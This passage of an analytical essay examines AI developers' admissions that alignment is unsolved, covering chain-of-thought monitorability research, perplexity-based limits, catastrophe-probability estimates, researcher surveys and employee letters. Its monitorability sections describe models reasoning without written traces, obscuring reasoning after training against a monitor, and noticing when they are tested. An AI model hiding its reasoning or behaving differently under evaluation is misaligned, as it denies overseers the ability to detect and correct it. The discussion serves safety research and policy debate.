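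Two months after the essay, OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which lists Pachocki among its authors. The paper reports experiments measuring how much a model can do without written reasoning and how far it can control what it writes. Both abilities ought to make monitoring harder, because a monitor cannot read reasoning that is not written down, and a model that can control its written reasoning could use it to mislead a reader. Better basic training and some design changes increased what models could do without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning, and training on text produced by other models, could increase their control over what they write.

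The researchers call both measures imperfect. A model that could disguise its reasoning may never do so, and the study does not claim to have caught one doing it. But they conclude that models will become harder to monitor in this way as they grow more intelligent. The finding about basic training supports this conclusion, because the improvement that makes a model smarter also makes it less dependent on reasoning that people can read. OpenAI describes monitorability as a core pillar of its safety cases, the structured arguments a developer makes that a system is safe enough to train or use. Safety cases that depend on reading a model's reasoning will therefore get weaker as models become more dangerous.

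OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gives as one of its aims finding safety methods that become more effective as models become more capable. Chain-of-thought monitoring looked like such a method, and Pachocki still calls the idea "appealingly scalable", but OpenAI's own evidence indicates that it is becoming less effective as models advance.

Some evidence suggests that developers could reverse the decline. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model for written reasoning that is informative about its eventual answer. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less readable for different reasons, including one trained against a monitor until it learned to obscure what it was doing. Monitorability improved in all three. The extra training also made monitors better at predicting unsafe responses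 from models that had not been degraded first.

The method needs no monitor during training, so it avoids directly teaching a model to fool one. But it does put training pressure on the chain of thought, which OpenAI has tried not to do. Success with three deliberately degraded models also does not show that the method would work on a frontier model that has learned to manage its own reasoning. Pachocki, too, thinks the difficulties are "not necessarily insurmountable", and he is hopeful about monitors that read activity inside the network as well as the text it produces. At present, neither he nor Bakker and Anwar can offer a replacement that developers know will work on the next generation of models.

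### What "no lab has solved alignment" says

Pachocki ends with the sentence that campaigners are most likely to quote. He believes that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He does not say that training a larger model today is irresponsible, and he leaves open that scaling more slowly could be responsible for years. A campaigner who ends the quotation after "solved alignment" broadens his claim and omits the part about current training.

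He also makes a claim about every lab, though he has inside knowledge of only one. But a rival that had solved alignment would have strong reasons to announce it, and none has.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* remarks that the statement reads oddly coming from the head of research at the company releasing products fastest. Pachocki also says that OpenAI is directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier, though he doubts that the research community as a whole should choose a great acceleration. He had signed an open letter in July asking the US government to pace AI development, so his essay was not a sudden change of mind. Altman shared the essay and called it important, which makes it hard to treat as one employee's private doubt.

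Pachocki proposes using automated research to find better alignment methods, and slowing down where necessary until those methods can be trusted. He wants today's voluntary safety policies to become mandatory standards for continued development, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. He also argues that defenders will need powerful AI to counter other people's systems, which bears on whether a halt would be wise.

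### Limits on intelligence

His next essay tries to say where such a standard could draw the line. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposes that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it has not seen. For each token, take the probability that the model gave to the one that actually came next. The log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

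L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(next token, given the tokens before it)

Here N is the number of tokens, and a lower L means better predictions. On OpenAI's main test set, L was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and it is below 0.8 for the company's latest models. Assuming natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical (geometric mean) probability given to the correct token rose from about 37% to 40% and then to more than 45%.

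Small changes in the score came with large gains in capability. Pachocki associates the first score with fluent conversation, the second with productive step-by-step reasoning, and scores below 0.8 with transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. He says it was not at all clear beforehand that those abilities would appear at those scores. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he expects more new abilities between 0.7 and 0.68, does not know what they will be, and concedes that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

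Admitting that a model's abilities can be unpredictable is different from admitting that alignment is unsolved. Even a company with good methods for controlling a known danger would struggle to prepare for an ability it has not thought to look for. The admission also supports a premise missing from the usual argument for a halt, that trouble could come with the next few models and not only with a distant superintelligence, though the support is partial because an unpredictable ability need not be dangerous.

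Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. He expects current methods of auditing alignment to degrade further, and models to get better at noticing when someone is testing or training them. He also thinks AI-driven research could produce many rapid advances in basic training as soon as 2027. He thinks AI will probably help with alignment and monitoring as well, but not fast enough to keep up with capabilities if they accelerate as much as they could.

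That last judgement seriously qualifies OpenAI's 2023 plan, which relied on automated researchers to solve alignment and was announced without any limit on capabilities. OpenAI's chief scientist now expects such automation to speed up the danger more than the solution, unless developers agree to some restraint.

Pachocki's proposal gave neither a first limit nor a date for it to take effect, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Perplexity is also awkward to regulate. Companies use different data and divide text into tokens differently, so their scores are hard to compare, and OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code.

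A more damaging objection, which Mowshowitz (2026) raises in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, is that the published perplexity scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all the progress in those years came from later stages of training, including the shift to reasoning models, and a limit based on perplexity alone would have missed it. Pachocki acknowledges that written reasoning makes models more capable without lowering perplexity. His proposal also refers to "other measurements", but how well it would work depends largely on what those are. Mowshowitz still thinks perplexity is a useful measure, and so do some outside evaluators. In the monitorability study, models with lower perplexity also did better without written reasoning, which is another reason to track it.

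### Aligned but out of control

Eight days later, Altman and Brockman went further, writing in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that even perfectly aligned AI might not be safe, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

Most of the companies' earlier texts treated alignment as the problem left to solve. Altman and Brockman distinguish it from control. An AI could run a country's electricity grid exactly as its operators want, using methods that no engineer can follow. The AI would be aligned, but the operators would have lost control of the grid, because they could not tell whether a strange decision was a mistake and could not take over if they changed their minds.

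Altman and Brockman say that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. If they are right, solving alignment would not be enough to justify building superintelligence without limits. That would strengthen the usual argument for a halt in one respect, since its rule that nobody should build what they cannot control would still apply after a breakthrough in alignment. But their statement is weaker evidence than a report on failing monitors, because it is a judgement about a hypothetical machine to which they have no special access.

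They do not want to stop either. The post calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", within limits that loosen as human capabilities and confidence in safety techniques grow. Under the proposal, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and the test for the first threshold should be monitorability. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman says that monitorability and alignment will be the immediate constraints, soon followed by the question of how much smarter than people AI should be. He calls the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot. OpenAI adds that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control, but it does not say who would decide whether humans would keep control.

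### The more hopeful claims

The same people also report progress. Pachocki credits GPT-6 Astra's better alignment to advances that OpenAI had worked on for a long time. He gives no figure for the improvement in the essay, so a reader cannot tell whether "significantly better" means half as many failures or a tenth as many, or in what situations. Even if he is right, a model that misbehaves less often than its predecessor can still be more dangerous if it can do more damage and is harder to monitor. Pachocki himself worries that progress in alignment may not sufficiently outstrip progress in intelligence.

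Leike, who led OpenAI's effort on alignment before leaving for Anthropic in 2024, wrote in 2026 that alignment is not solved but increasingly looks solvable. Given his experience, this is better evidence about the prospects for solving it than an executive's general confidence, but he agrees with the pessimists that it is unsolved now. Sanders and Casar could accurately quote the first half of his judgement, and a developer could accurately quote the second.

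### What changed between 2023 and 2026

The table sets the main texts side by side.

| Date | Author | Systems meant | What is missing | Remedy proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Anthropic (*Core Views*) | Very powerful future AI | A way to train it to behave well reliably | Research suited to each scenario; an alarm if the problem proves unsolvable |
| May 2023 | OpenAI | Superintelligence | The technical ability to make it safe | Coordination between developers; an international inspectorate |
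| July 2023 | Leike and Sutskever, for OpenAI | AI much smarter than people | A way to steer it once people cannot supervise it | An automated alignment researcher; a solution within four years |
| April 2025 | Google DeepMind | AGI, including systems beyond human level | Reliable oversight of systems more capable than their overseers | AI-assisted oversight; monitoring and access controls |
| November 2025 | OpenAI, quoted by Das | Superintelligence | Robust alignment and control | More research; shared safety standards |
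| 6 September 2026 | Pachocki | Current models and those of the next few years | Values that generalise; monitoring that keeps up | Automated research; mandatory safety standards; slowdowns |
| 22 November 2026 | Pachocki, for OpenAI | The next generations of models | A successor to chain-of-thought monitoring | A common limit, based partly on perplexity |
| 30 November 2026 | Altman and Brockman, for OpenAI | Superintelligence and the steps towards it | Human control, even over aligned AI | Limits relative to people; proof of safeguards at each threshold |

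In 2023 the companies treated alignment as a problem with future systems, and OpenAI compared the risks of its existing models to those of other internet technologies. By September 2026 its chief scientist thought that the industry could not responsibly sustain its current pace for much longer. Amodei describes a similar change of mind over a few months in 2026. Anthropic had always put substantial effort into safety research, but he became convinced that this was not enough and that capabilities had to advance more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up.

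The reasons also changed. In 2023 OpenAI argued mostly from the limits of human supervision. That is a good argument, but people outside OpenAI could have made it too. The later texts report things that only a developer could easily know, such as failures during internal use and the results of monitoring tests. This makes them much better evidence for the first inference, from the admission that alignment is unsolved to the conclusion that it is.

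OpenAI still expects AI to do much of the alignment research, and it still has no method known to work on a superintelligence, with less than a year left of the four it gave itself. In *our principles*, the company says it expects periods when it will have to work with governments and other developers to make sure serious alignment problems are sufficiently solved before it goes further. Pachocki's essays are the closest it has come to saying that such a period is near. For a campaigner who wants to stop current training, they are therefore better to quote than the 2023 announcement, as long as the quotation includes the words "at maximum speed".

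## Developers' estimates of the chance of catastrophe

Executives gave most of their best-known estimates of the chance of catastrophe aloud, in a sentence or two, and rarely explained how they reached them. Such an estimate, known informally as a p(doom), often omits what the speaker means by doom, when they expect it, and whether they assume governments will try to prevent it, though it sounds more precise than an admission that alignment is unsolved.

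### Amodei, Musk and Altman

At the Axios AI + DC Summit in September 2025, Amodei put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25%. According to Mint, he meant events that could destabilise society, threaten humanity's existence or involve severe misuse of AI, and he gave the other 75% to highly positive results. Mint reports no timeframe or calculation for the estimate. Amodei did say that human choices and governance could change the outcome, so the 25% probably already accounts for the safeguards he expects people to adopt.

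In October 2023, according to ControlAI's list, he put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%. Two years later he gave only the top of that range, 25%. He might have become more worried, but he described the outcome differently each time, and either description could cover outcomes that the other excludes.

In March 2025 Senator Ted Cruz asked Musk how real the prospect was of killer robots annihilating humanity. Musk answered "20% likely, maybe 10%", and when Cruz asked for a timeframe, "5 to 10 years". In February he had given an 80% chance of a good outcome and "only 20% chance of annihilation". He gave no reasons in either of the extracts that ControlAI prints, and he probably did not calculate the March estimate, since he halved it within a single answer. His February figures add up to 100%, which leaves no room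 for a future in which people survive but live badly, such as under a permanent dictatorship.

In February 2026 Musk said it would be "foolish to assume that there's any way to maintain control" over something vastly more intelligent than people. If he still held his earlier estimate of a 10–20% chance of catastrophe, he thought people would probably lose control of AI but probably survive. An advocate who wants to show that control is an unsolved problem should therefore quote his remark about control rather than the estimate, which makes him sound much more confident about control than he is.

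Altman gives no percentage in ControlAI's list of his remarks. In January 2023 he described the bad case as "lights out for all of us", which is a statement about severity. In October 2025 he agreed that superintelligence was still the greatest threat to humanity, but this ranks it against other threats, and the greatest threat can still be unlikely. He came closest to giving a probability in July 2015, when he said that AI will "probably, most likely" lead to the end of the world, but that there will be great companies in the meantime. Taken literally, this is an estimate above 50%, higher than Amodei's or Musk's. But it sounds like a joke, and he said it before OpenAI existed.

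Pichai gives no number either, but he has explained how an executive can call the underlying risk high and remain optimistic. In June 2025 he said that if p(doom) really is high, at some point all of humanity will work to bring it down. On this view, catastrophe is less likely than the danger alone would suggest because people will respond. An estimate that is optimistic for this reason depends on people acting, so it is not a reason to do nothing.

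### Hinton's estimates

Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 and no longer speaks for a developer. Axios gives his estimate as a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction. In September 2026 he told the BBC's *Newsnight* that 10% was "not an unreasonable estimate" of the risk that AI wipes out humanity in the next ten years. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that he also said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it".

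That week, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%, so Hinton may have been endorsing a number already in the news. Hinton's own figure is over 50%, but he tends to give a lower one to take account of what well-informed colleagues think, which is a reasonable way to handle uncertainty. But this means his public estimate is not fully independent of theirs, so a list that includes both his number and theirs counts some opinions twice.

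### Why the numbers are not comparable

| Who and when | Estimate | Event | Period | Policy assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, October 2023 | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation | Not stated | Not stated |
| Amodei, September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly", including through misuse | Not stated | Not stated, but he says governance matters |
| Musk, March 2025 | 10–20% | Killer robots annihilate humanity | 5–10 years | Not stated |
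| Hinton, September 2026 | 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years | Not stated |
| Marcus Williams (OpenAI), September 2026 | 70% | Human extinction | 3 years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| 272 experts, late 2025 | More than 10% for each of 18 risks | For example, over 1 million deaths or over $100 billion lost | 2025–2030 | Business as usual |

The events differ enormously in scale. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study that asked the 272 experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds. Under its definition, a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would be catastrophic. Even the collapse of civilisation would be much less severe than extinction. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues, people live in many places and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees, so a process that destroyed the world's institutions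 would need some further mechanism to kill all the survivors. The catastrophe Amodei described in 2023 might therefore leave billions of people alive.

The periods matter too. If the risk were the same every year, a probability P over T years would correspond to a yearly risk of

1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

If the annual risk is constant, Hinton's figure comes to about 1% a year, Musk's to between 1% and 4%, depending on which ends of his ranges one uses, and Williams's to about 33%. The real risk is unlikely to be constant, since it presumably grows as the systems become more capable, but the conversion puts the estimates in the same unit. Amodei's estimate cannot be converted because he named no period.

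Journalists can also accidentally change the period an estimate covers. Hubinger spoke of "the next decade", which runs to 2036. The summary in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) uses "this decade", which ends about six years sooner.

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Williams gave his 70% estimate for a world with no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. Quoting it as his overall forecast would be a mistake, because he may expect governments to act. But for someone deciding whether to act, a conditional estimate is more useful than an unconditional one, because it describes what the speaker expects if nobody does.

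None of these figures is the probability that alignment fails. A terrorist who made a virus with an AI's help would count towards Amodei's 25% even if the AI had done exactly what the terrorist wanted. On the other hand, some failures of alignment might do little damage. Roughly,

P(catastrophe) = P(alignment fails) × P(catastrophe if it fails) + P(catastrophe by other routes)

Two people can have the same p(doom) and disagree sharply about alignment. One might think that alignment has a 50% chance of failing, that such a failure would lead to catastrophe 30% of the time, and that other routes add 10 percentage points, for a total of 25%. Another might also arrive at 25% by thinking that alignment has only a 10% chance of failing, that half of such failures would be catastrophic, and that misuse and other routes add 20 percentage points.

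### The 2023 extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (May 2023) said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", like pandemics and nuclear war, but gave no percentage for that risk. Its signatories included Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and the heads of two smaller developers, Mustafa Suleyman (then at Inflection AI) and Emad Mostaque of Stability AI. The chief technology officers of OpenAI and Microsoft and two co-founders of Musk's xAI also signed.

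The statement's clear advantage over the interviews is that everyone who signed it endorsed the same words. Those words name extinction, so readers don't have to guess whether a signatory meant job losses or a financial crash. But the statement gives no probability or time period, and it doesn't mention alignment. People who put the chance of extinction at 1% and at 50% could both sign it. The Center for AI Safety says it kept the text short to make severe risks easier to discuss and to show how many experts take them seriously. The statement is good evidence that many do, and a more exact text would probably have attracted fewer signatures.

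The statement also asks only for priority. Governments treat pandemics as a priority by watching for outbreaks and developing vaccines, without banning biology. An executive could sign the statement and start a new training run the next day without contradicting it. The open letter asking for a six-month pause had appeared earlier that year, so anyone who wanted to make a different request had one available. A campaigner can fairly cite the signatures as an admission that extinction is a serious possibility, but not as support for a halt.

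### What AI researchers estimate

The executives own or run companies that could gain or lose a great deal from how people see AI. The best source for the views of people with less at stake is a series of surveys of AI researchers that Katja Grace led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. As she explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, her team wrote in 2023 to every researcher it could reach who had published in six leading venues for AI research, about 20,000 people. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. The team also paid participants, to attract people with no special interest in the subject.

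*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high probabilities.

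The team ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, says the team sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 of them. The median on the same question had doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. When the team combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome this bad, and 26% gave at least 25%.

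The median doubled, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a fairly small shift in opinion can move the median straight from 5% to 10%. The answers also predate the models and incidents of 2025 and 2026, so they don't show how researchers reacted to the Hugging Face attack.

Commercial interest does not seem to explain the results. In 2023 the median estimate was at least 5% among industry researchers and also among university researchers. Portfolio adds that employees of frontier developers are probably under-represented in the newest sample, because their companies now publish less in the venues the team sampled. The survey is therefore less useful for learning what those employees think, but more useful as an outside check on their employers.

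About 15% of the researchers contacted took part in the 2023 survey, and about 10% in the latest one. If worried researchers are more likely to respond, the results will overstate how worried researchers are in general. AI Impacts has several replies to this concern for 2023. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey, so few can have quit because questions about extinction annoyed them. Researchers who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median estimate of 5%, the same as everyone else.

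This last reply is persuasive, because a person who has hardly thought about a danger is unlikely to join a survey to warn people about it. But it also shows that some of the answers are first guesses by people who know a lot about AI and have barely considered this question. Those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher answers, so more thought did not make the worry go away.

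Selection can greatly change a survey's result when nobody controls for it. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard, the audience answered a slightly altered version of the 2023 question. Their mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers'. Estimates of p(doom) from conferences and online polls may be skewed in the same way.

In 2023 Grace's team randomly gave each researcher one of three versions of the extinction question. The broad version had no time limit, a second asked only about the next 100 years, and a third asked only about catastrophes caused by people's inability to control AI. The median answer was 5% for the broad version but 10% for one of the narrower versions. One person could not consistently hold both estimates, because the broad question covers everything in the narrower ones. Different people answered each version, and rounding may exaggerate the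 gap, but the gap is still a reason not to treat 5% and 10% as measurements.

Researchers' answers about timing were much more inconsistent. In the latest survey, they estimated an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. For automating every occupation, the year was 2098.

The extinction question also combines two outcomes, literal extinction and permanent disempowerment. Grace concedes that she cannot tell how much of the probability belongs to each, though she sees some evidence that extinction's share is low. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the headlines of early 2024 as variations on the claim that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, which leaves out disempowerment.

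A University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers appears to show the opposite. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answers that the survey "suggests not". According to Portfolio, only 3% of respondents named existential risk as their main concern when asked to answer in their own words. AI Impacts objects that the survey's response rate was only 4%. Even if the 3% figure is accurate, the two results are compatible, because a person can believe in a 10% chance of disaster and still worry more about something that is already happening. Grace's respondents followed this pattern, with 83% saying that AI's power to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, against 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals.

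The researchers also disagreed about whether the danger justified a slowdown. When asked which speed of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster speed, 34% a slower speed and 29% the current speed. Support for a "much slower" pace had grown only from 5% to 9% since the previous survey.

### Estimates without a model

Nobody has a physical model of human extinction by AI or a record of past forecasts to check, as weather forecasters have for rain. Critics conclude that the estimates are feelings expressed as percentages, and Hinton came close to conceding this when he said that nobody knows how to make the estimate. Humanity's survival to 2036 would not refute his 10% estimate, because he thought survival was nine times as likely as extinction.

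Researchers have a poor record on a related question, how fast AI will progress. In 2016 they gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. By the end of 2024 that date had moved to 2042. Because their forecasts keep moving in the same direction, they have probably been repeatedly expecting progress to be too slow. This is a reason not to trust their estimates of the danger to within a few percentage points, though it does not show whether those estimates are too high or too low.

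Grace agrees that the survey's forecasts are rough and that people should not act on the exact numbers, but she argues that governments have to guess anyway. A government that lets development continue is betting that the risk is small enough, even if nobody writes down a figure, and the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. She also points out that people used to say nobody in AI was worried, which a survey can refute even if every estimate in it is badly wrong.

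The other reply is that the exact number hardly matters. As Axios observes, almost nobody would accept a 10% risk of disaster from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor, and the same is true of much smaller risks. If each flight had a 1% chance of crashing, an airport with 1,000 departures a day would lose ten aircraft daily on average. Even a tenth of Hinton's estimate would be too high a risk for any airline to operate. A sceptic would have to argue that the estimates are many thousands of times too high to bring the risk down to what people accept from air travel.

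One experiment suggests that estimates of extinction risk may depend heavily on how the question is asked. AI Impacts describes a 2023 study in which researchers gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". These people's estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. Grace replies that, to her knowledge, the effect has appeared only once, and that a person who means 0.0001% would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%. She is probably right that few researchers who answer 10% mean one in a million. But the comparison with aviation works only if the estimates are roughly the right size, and nobody has yet shown which way of asking produces better ones.

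Another weakness of the comparison is that airlines know their accident rates from millions of flights, and engineers can test an aircraft before anyone boards it. A p(doom) of 1%, by contrast, may mean only that the speaker cannot rule out catastrophe. The comparison is therefore a better argument for demanding proof of safety than for believing any particular number.

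## Statements by employees and in securities filings

Readers tend to trust employees' statements and prospectuses more than chief executives' essays about the dangers of AI, because employees and directors face greater personal risks. A chief executive is unlikely to lose their job over such an essay, but an employee who says the same thing might lose both their job and valuable shares. Investors can sue directors who sign a misleading prospectus. Trusting employees more is often sensible, though it depends on how much the person had to lose. With a prospectus, the fear of lawsuits gives a company a reason to print warnings whether or not its directors believe them.

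### What staff risk by speaking

In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where he and Ilya Sutskever led the team that was supposed to solve superintelligence alignment by 2027. He wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI then disbanded the team. Leike criticized the company's priorities but did not claim that alignment was hopeless. Within weeks he was doing similar work at Anthropic.

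The same month, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that its paperwork allowed it to cancel the shares of people who refused. Altman apologised and OpenAI dropped the terms. In June, Semafor's *AI workers warn that companies are silencing their concerns* (2024) reported that thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, had objected in an open letter that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", including concerns about human extinction. They asked for better protection for whistleblowers. If speaking was that risky, other employees' silence is poor evidence that they were content.

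### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, had worked for three years on pretraining, the first main stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports that he moved to Anthropic only in 2026, partly because of its reputation for safety. Stanciuc's (2026) *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that when he resigned on 8 September, he said he was leaving the industry. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

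Coxon probably gave up more than Leike had, since Leike left for a competitor and Coxon resigned a few weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. Employees' shares usually vest over several years, so someone who had joined that year would normally have had mostly unvested shares.

Coxon accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. According to Free Press Journal's *It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade*, he thought many people at OpenAI had not fully grasped what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but that the company felt compelled to race because it expected someone less careful to get there first. He called this a "hubristic gamble" and said a company should not be making it in its internal chat channels. As Stanciuc explains, he thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate for the pressure the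 researchers were under, though he did not call it fake.

Most of Coxon's testimony is about people. He did not work on alignment, so his account is better evidence of how fast models are improving and what his colleagues say than of whether alignment methods will work. His most useful claim is that senior people say less in public than they believe. In a passage that Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) prints in full, he writes that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear to him in private. If so, the public warnings are understated. But Coxon named nobody, so outsiders cannot check. He may also have heard more fear than is typical, because worried people tend to confide in others who share the worry. He told WIRED that colleagues had described the next year or two as "crunch time for humanity"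 (Gonzales, *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, 2026).

### Hubinger's reply

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the part of the problem that Coxon knew less well. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, and said that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He added that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem.

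Stanciuc paraphrases this as an admission that Anthropic is not on a path to finding a plan. This is slightly stronger than what Hubinger wrote, because a project that is not clearly on track may still succeed. Hubinger's agreement with Coxon was also less exact than it seemed, since Coxon had written about the end of the decade and Hubinger about the next ten years.

It is unclear what Hubinger would count as a plan. Anthropic has many alignment research projects, so he presumably meant a plan he had good reason to expect to succeed. Leike, who also works at Anthropic, is more hopeful, so a campaigner who quotes only Hubinger will make the company's alignment researchers seem more uniformly pessimistic than they are.

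Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction probably caused him little trouble at Anthropic, whose chief executive had already given a 25% chance of things going very badly. Saying that the company had no plan was more awkward, because it criticized work he was leading and investors were about to read about the company. It is also the claim he was best placed to make. That statement is stronger evidence that alignment is unsolved than the percentage that made the headlines.

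*Gambling with our lives* (Huamani, 2026) reports that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon. That same week Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined its board and safety committee. Axios quotes him as expecting that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, "we will permanently lose control of it", in which case "most people could die". Christiano was a new director rather than an employee, but unlike most of the others, he says what he expects to happen if someone builds superintelligence before solving alignment. Hubinger, for example, says that the problem is unsolved and that the danger is great, without explaining how the two are connected. Christiano is more confident about the loss of control than about the deaths.

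### The July letter

Coxon, Hubinger and Leike had all signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" six weeks earlier. It appeared on 28 July 2026 with 1,134 signatories, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the total soon passed 1,200. Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, also signed.

The signatories write that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" of capabilities advancing faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They say that the world may then need more time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody has a way to slow everyone down together. They ask the US government to support international work on technical and political tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated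 AI development.

The signatories are asking for the ability to slow down later. As The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, they do not call for a stop or a pause. They also don't mention alignment by name. Their clearest admission is that the tools for a coordinated slowdown do not exist, which is as much a problem for people who want a halt as an argument in their favour.

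Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter was too soft, and Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces his clause-by-clause criticism. Soares argues that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it, and nobody would begin a joint statement by saying that the bridge could greatly improve commutes. He also complains that "emerging risks" could mean either current models breaking out of their test environments or future models replacing humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase is ambiguous but thinks it should be, so that people with very different views can sign.

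The letter's signatories disagreed about the risk, so no one person's view represents the whole group. Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave a 70% chance of extinction within three years if governments did nothing. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought the most likely outcomes were good. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not believe the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good without proper care, but signed because he preferred a planned attempt to an improvised one.

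Some of the comments are better evidence about alignment than the letter. Xerxes Dotiwalla, who works on AGI safety at Google DeepMind, wrote that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but "cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters". Pachocki, who works at a different company, described this problem of generalisation at much greater length in September.

### Why the signatories are not a sample

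*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from launch day, shows 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Mowshowitz quotes a count from that evening with slightly higher totals. Based on the number of employees each company has on LinkedIn, about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff had signed. Anthropic's percentage looks reasonable, since the company later reported roughly 5,300 employees to investors, close to the number on LinkedIn.

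Anthropic's staff may well be more worried than Google's, because Anthropic attracts people like Coxon who care about safety. But signing was also easier there, so the fivefold gap in signatures does not show that they are five times as worried. Anthropic endorsed the letter, and its chief executive and several co-founders signed it. OpenAI endorsed it too, and Altman said that his company had helped to shape the wording, as Axios reports in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An employee takes little risk by signing a text that the boss has approved, so the letter is a much weaker signal of sincerity than Coxon's resignation.

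Of the 1,134 signatories, 267, nearly a quarter, did not let the organisers print their names. Some may have feared for their careers, and others may only have wanted to avoid attention from strangers online.

The signatories are not a random sample of employees. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, and Mowshowitz thinks the effort focused on senior people. The list also includes recruiters and sales staff, who may know little more about alignment than an interested outsider. Almost nobody from Musk's xAI seems to have signed. Roughly 96% of staff at the three companies with the most signatories had not signed by that evening. Some disagreed, some were afraid, and many had probably not heard of the letter, which was only hours old.

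A few well-informed witnesses are enough to show that developers lack a method for aligning superintelligence, even if those witnesses are unrepresentative. But the letter cannot support the claim that "the people building AI want to slow it down", because that claim is about the whole workforce. An anonymous survey of randomly chosen employees could support it, but the survey of AI researchers described in the previous section probably includes too few people from frontier developers to do so.

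### Who wants a halt

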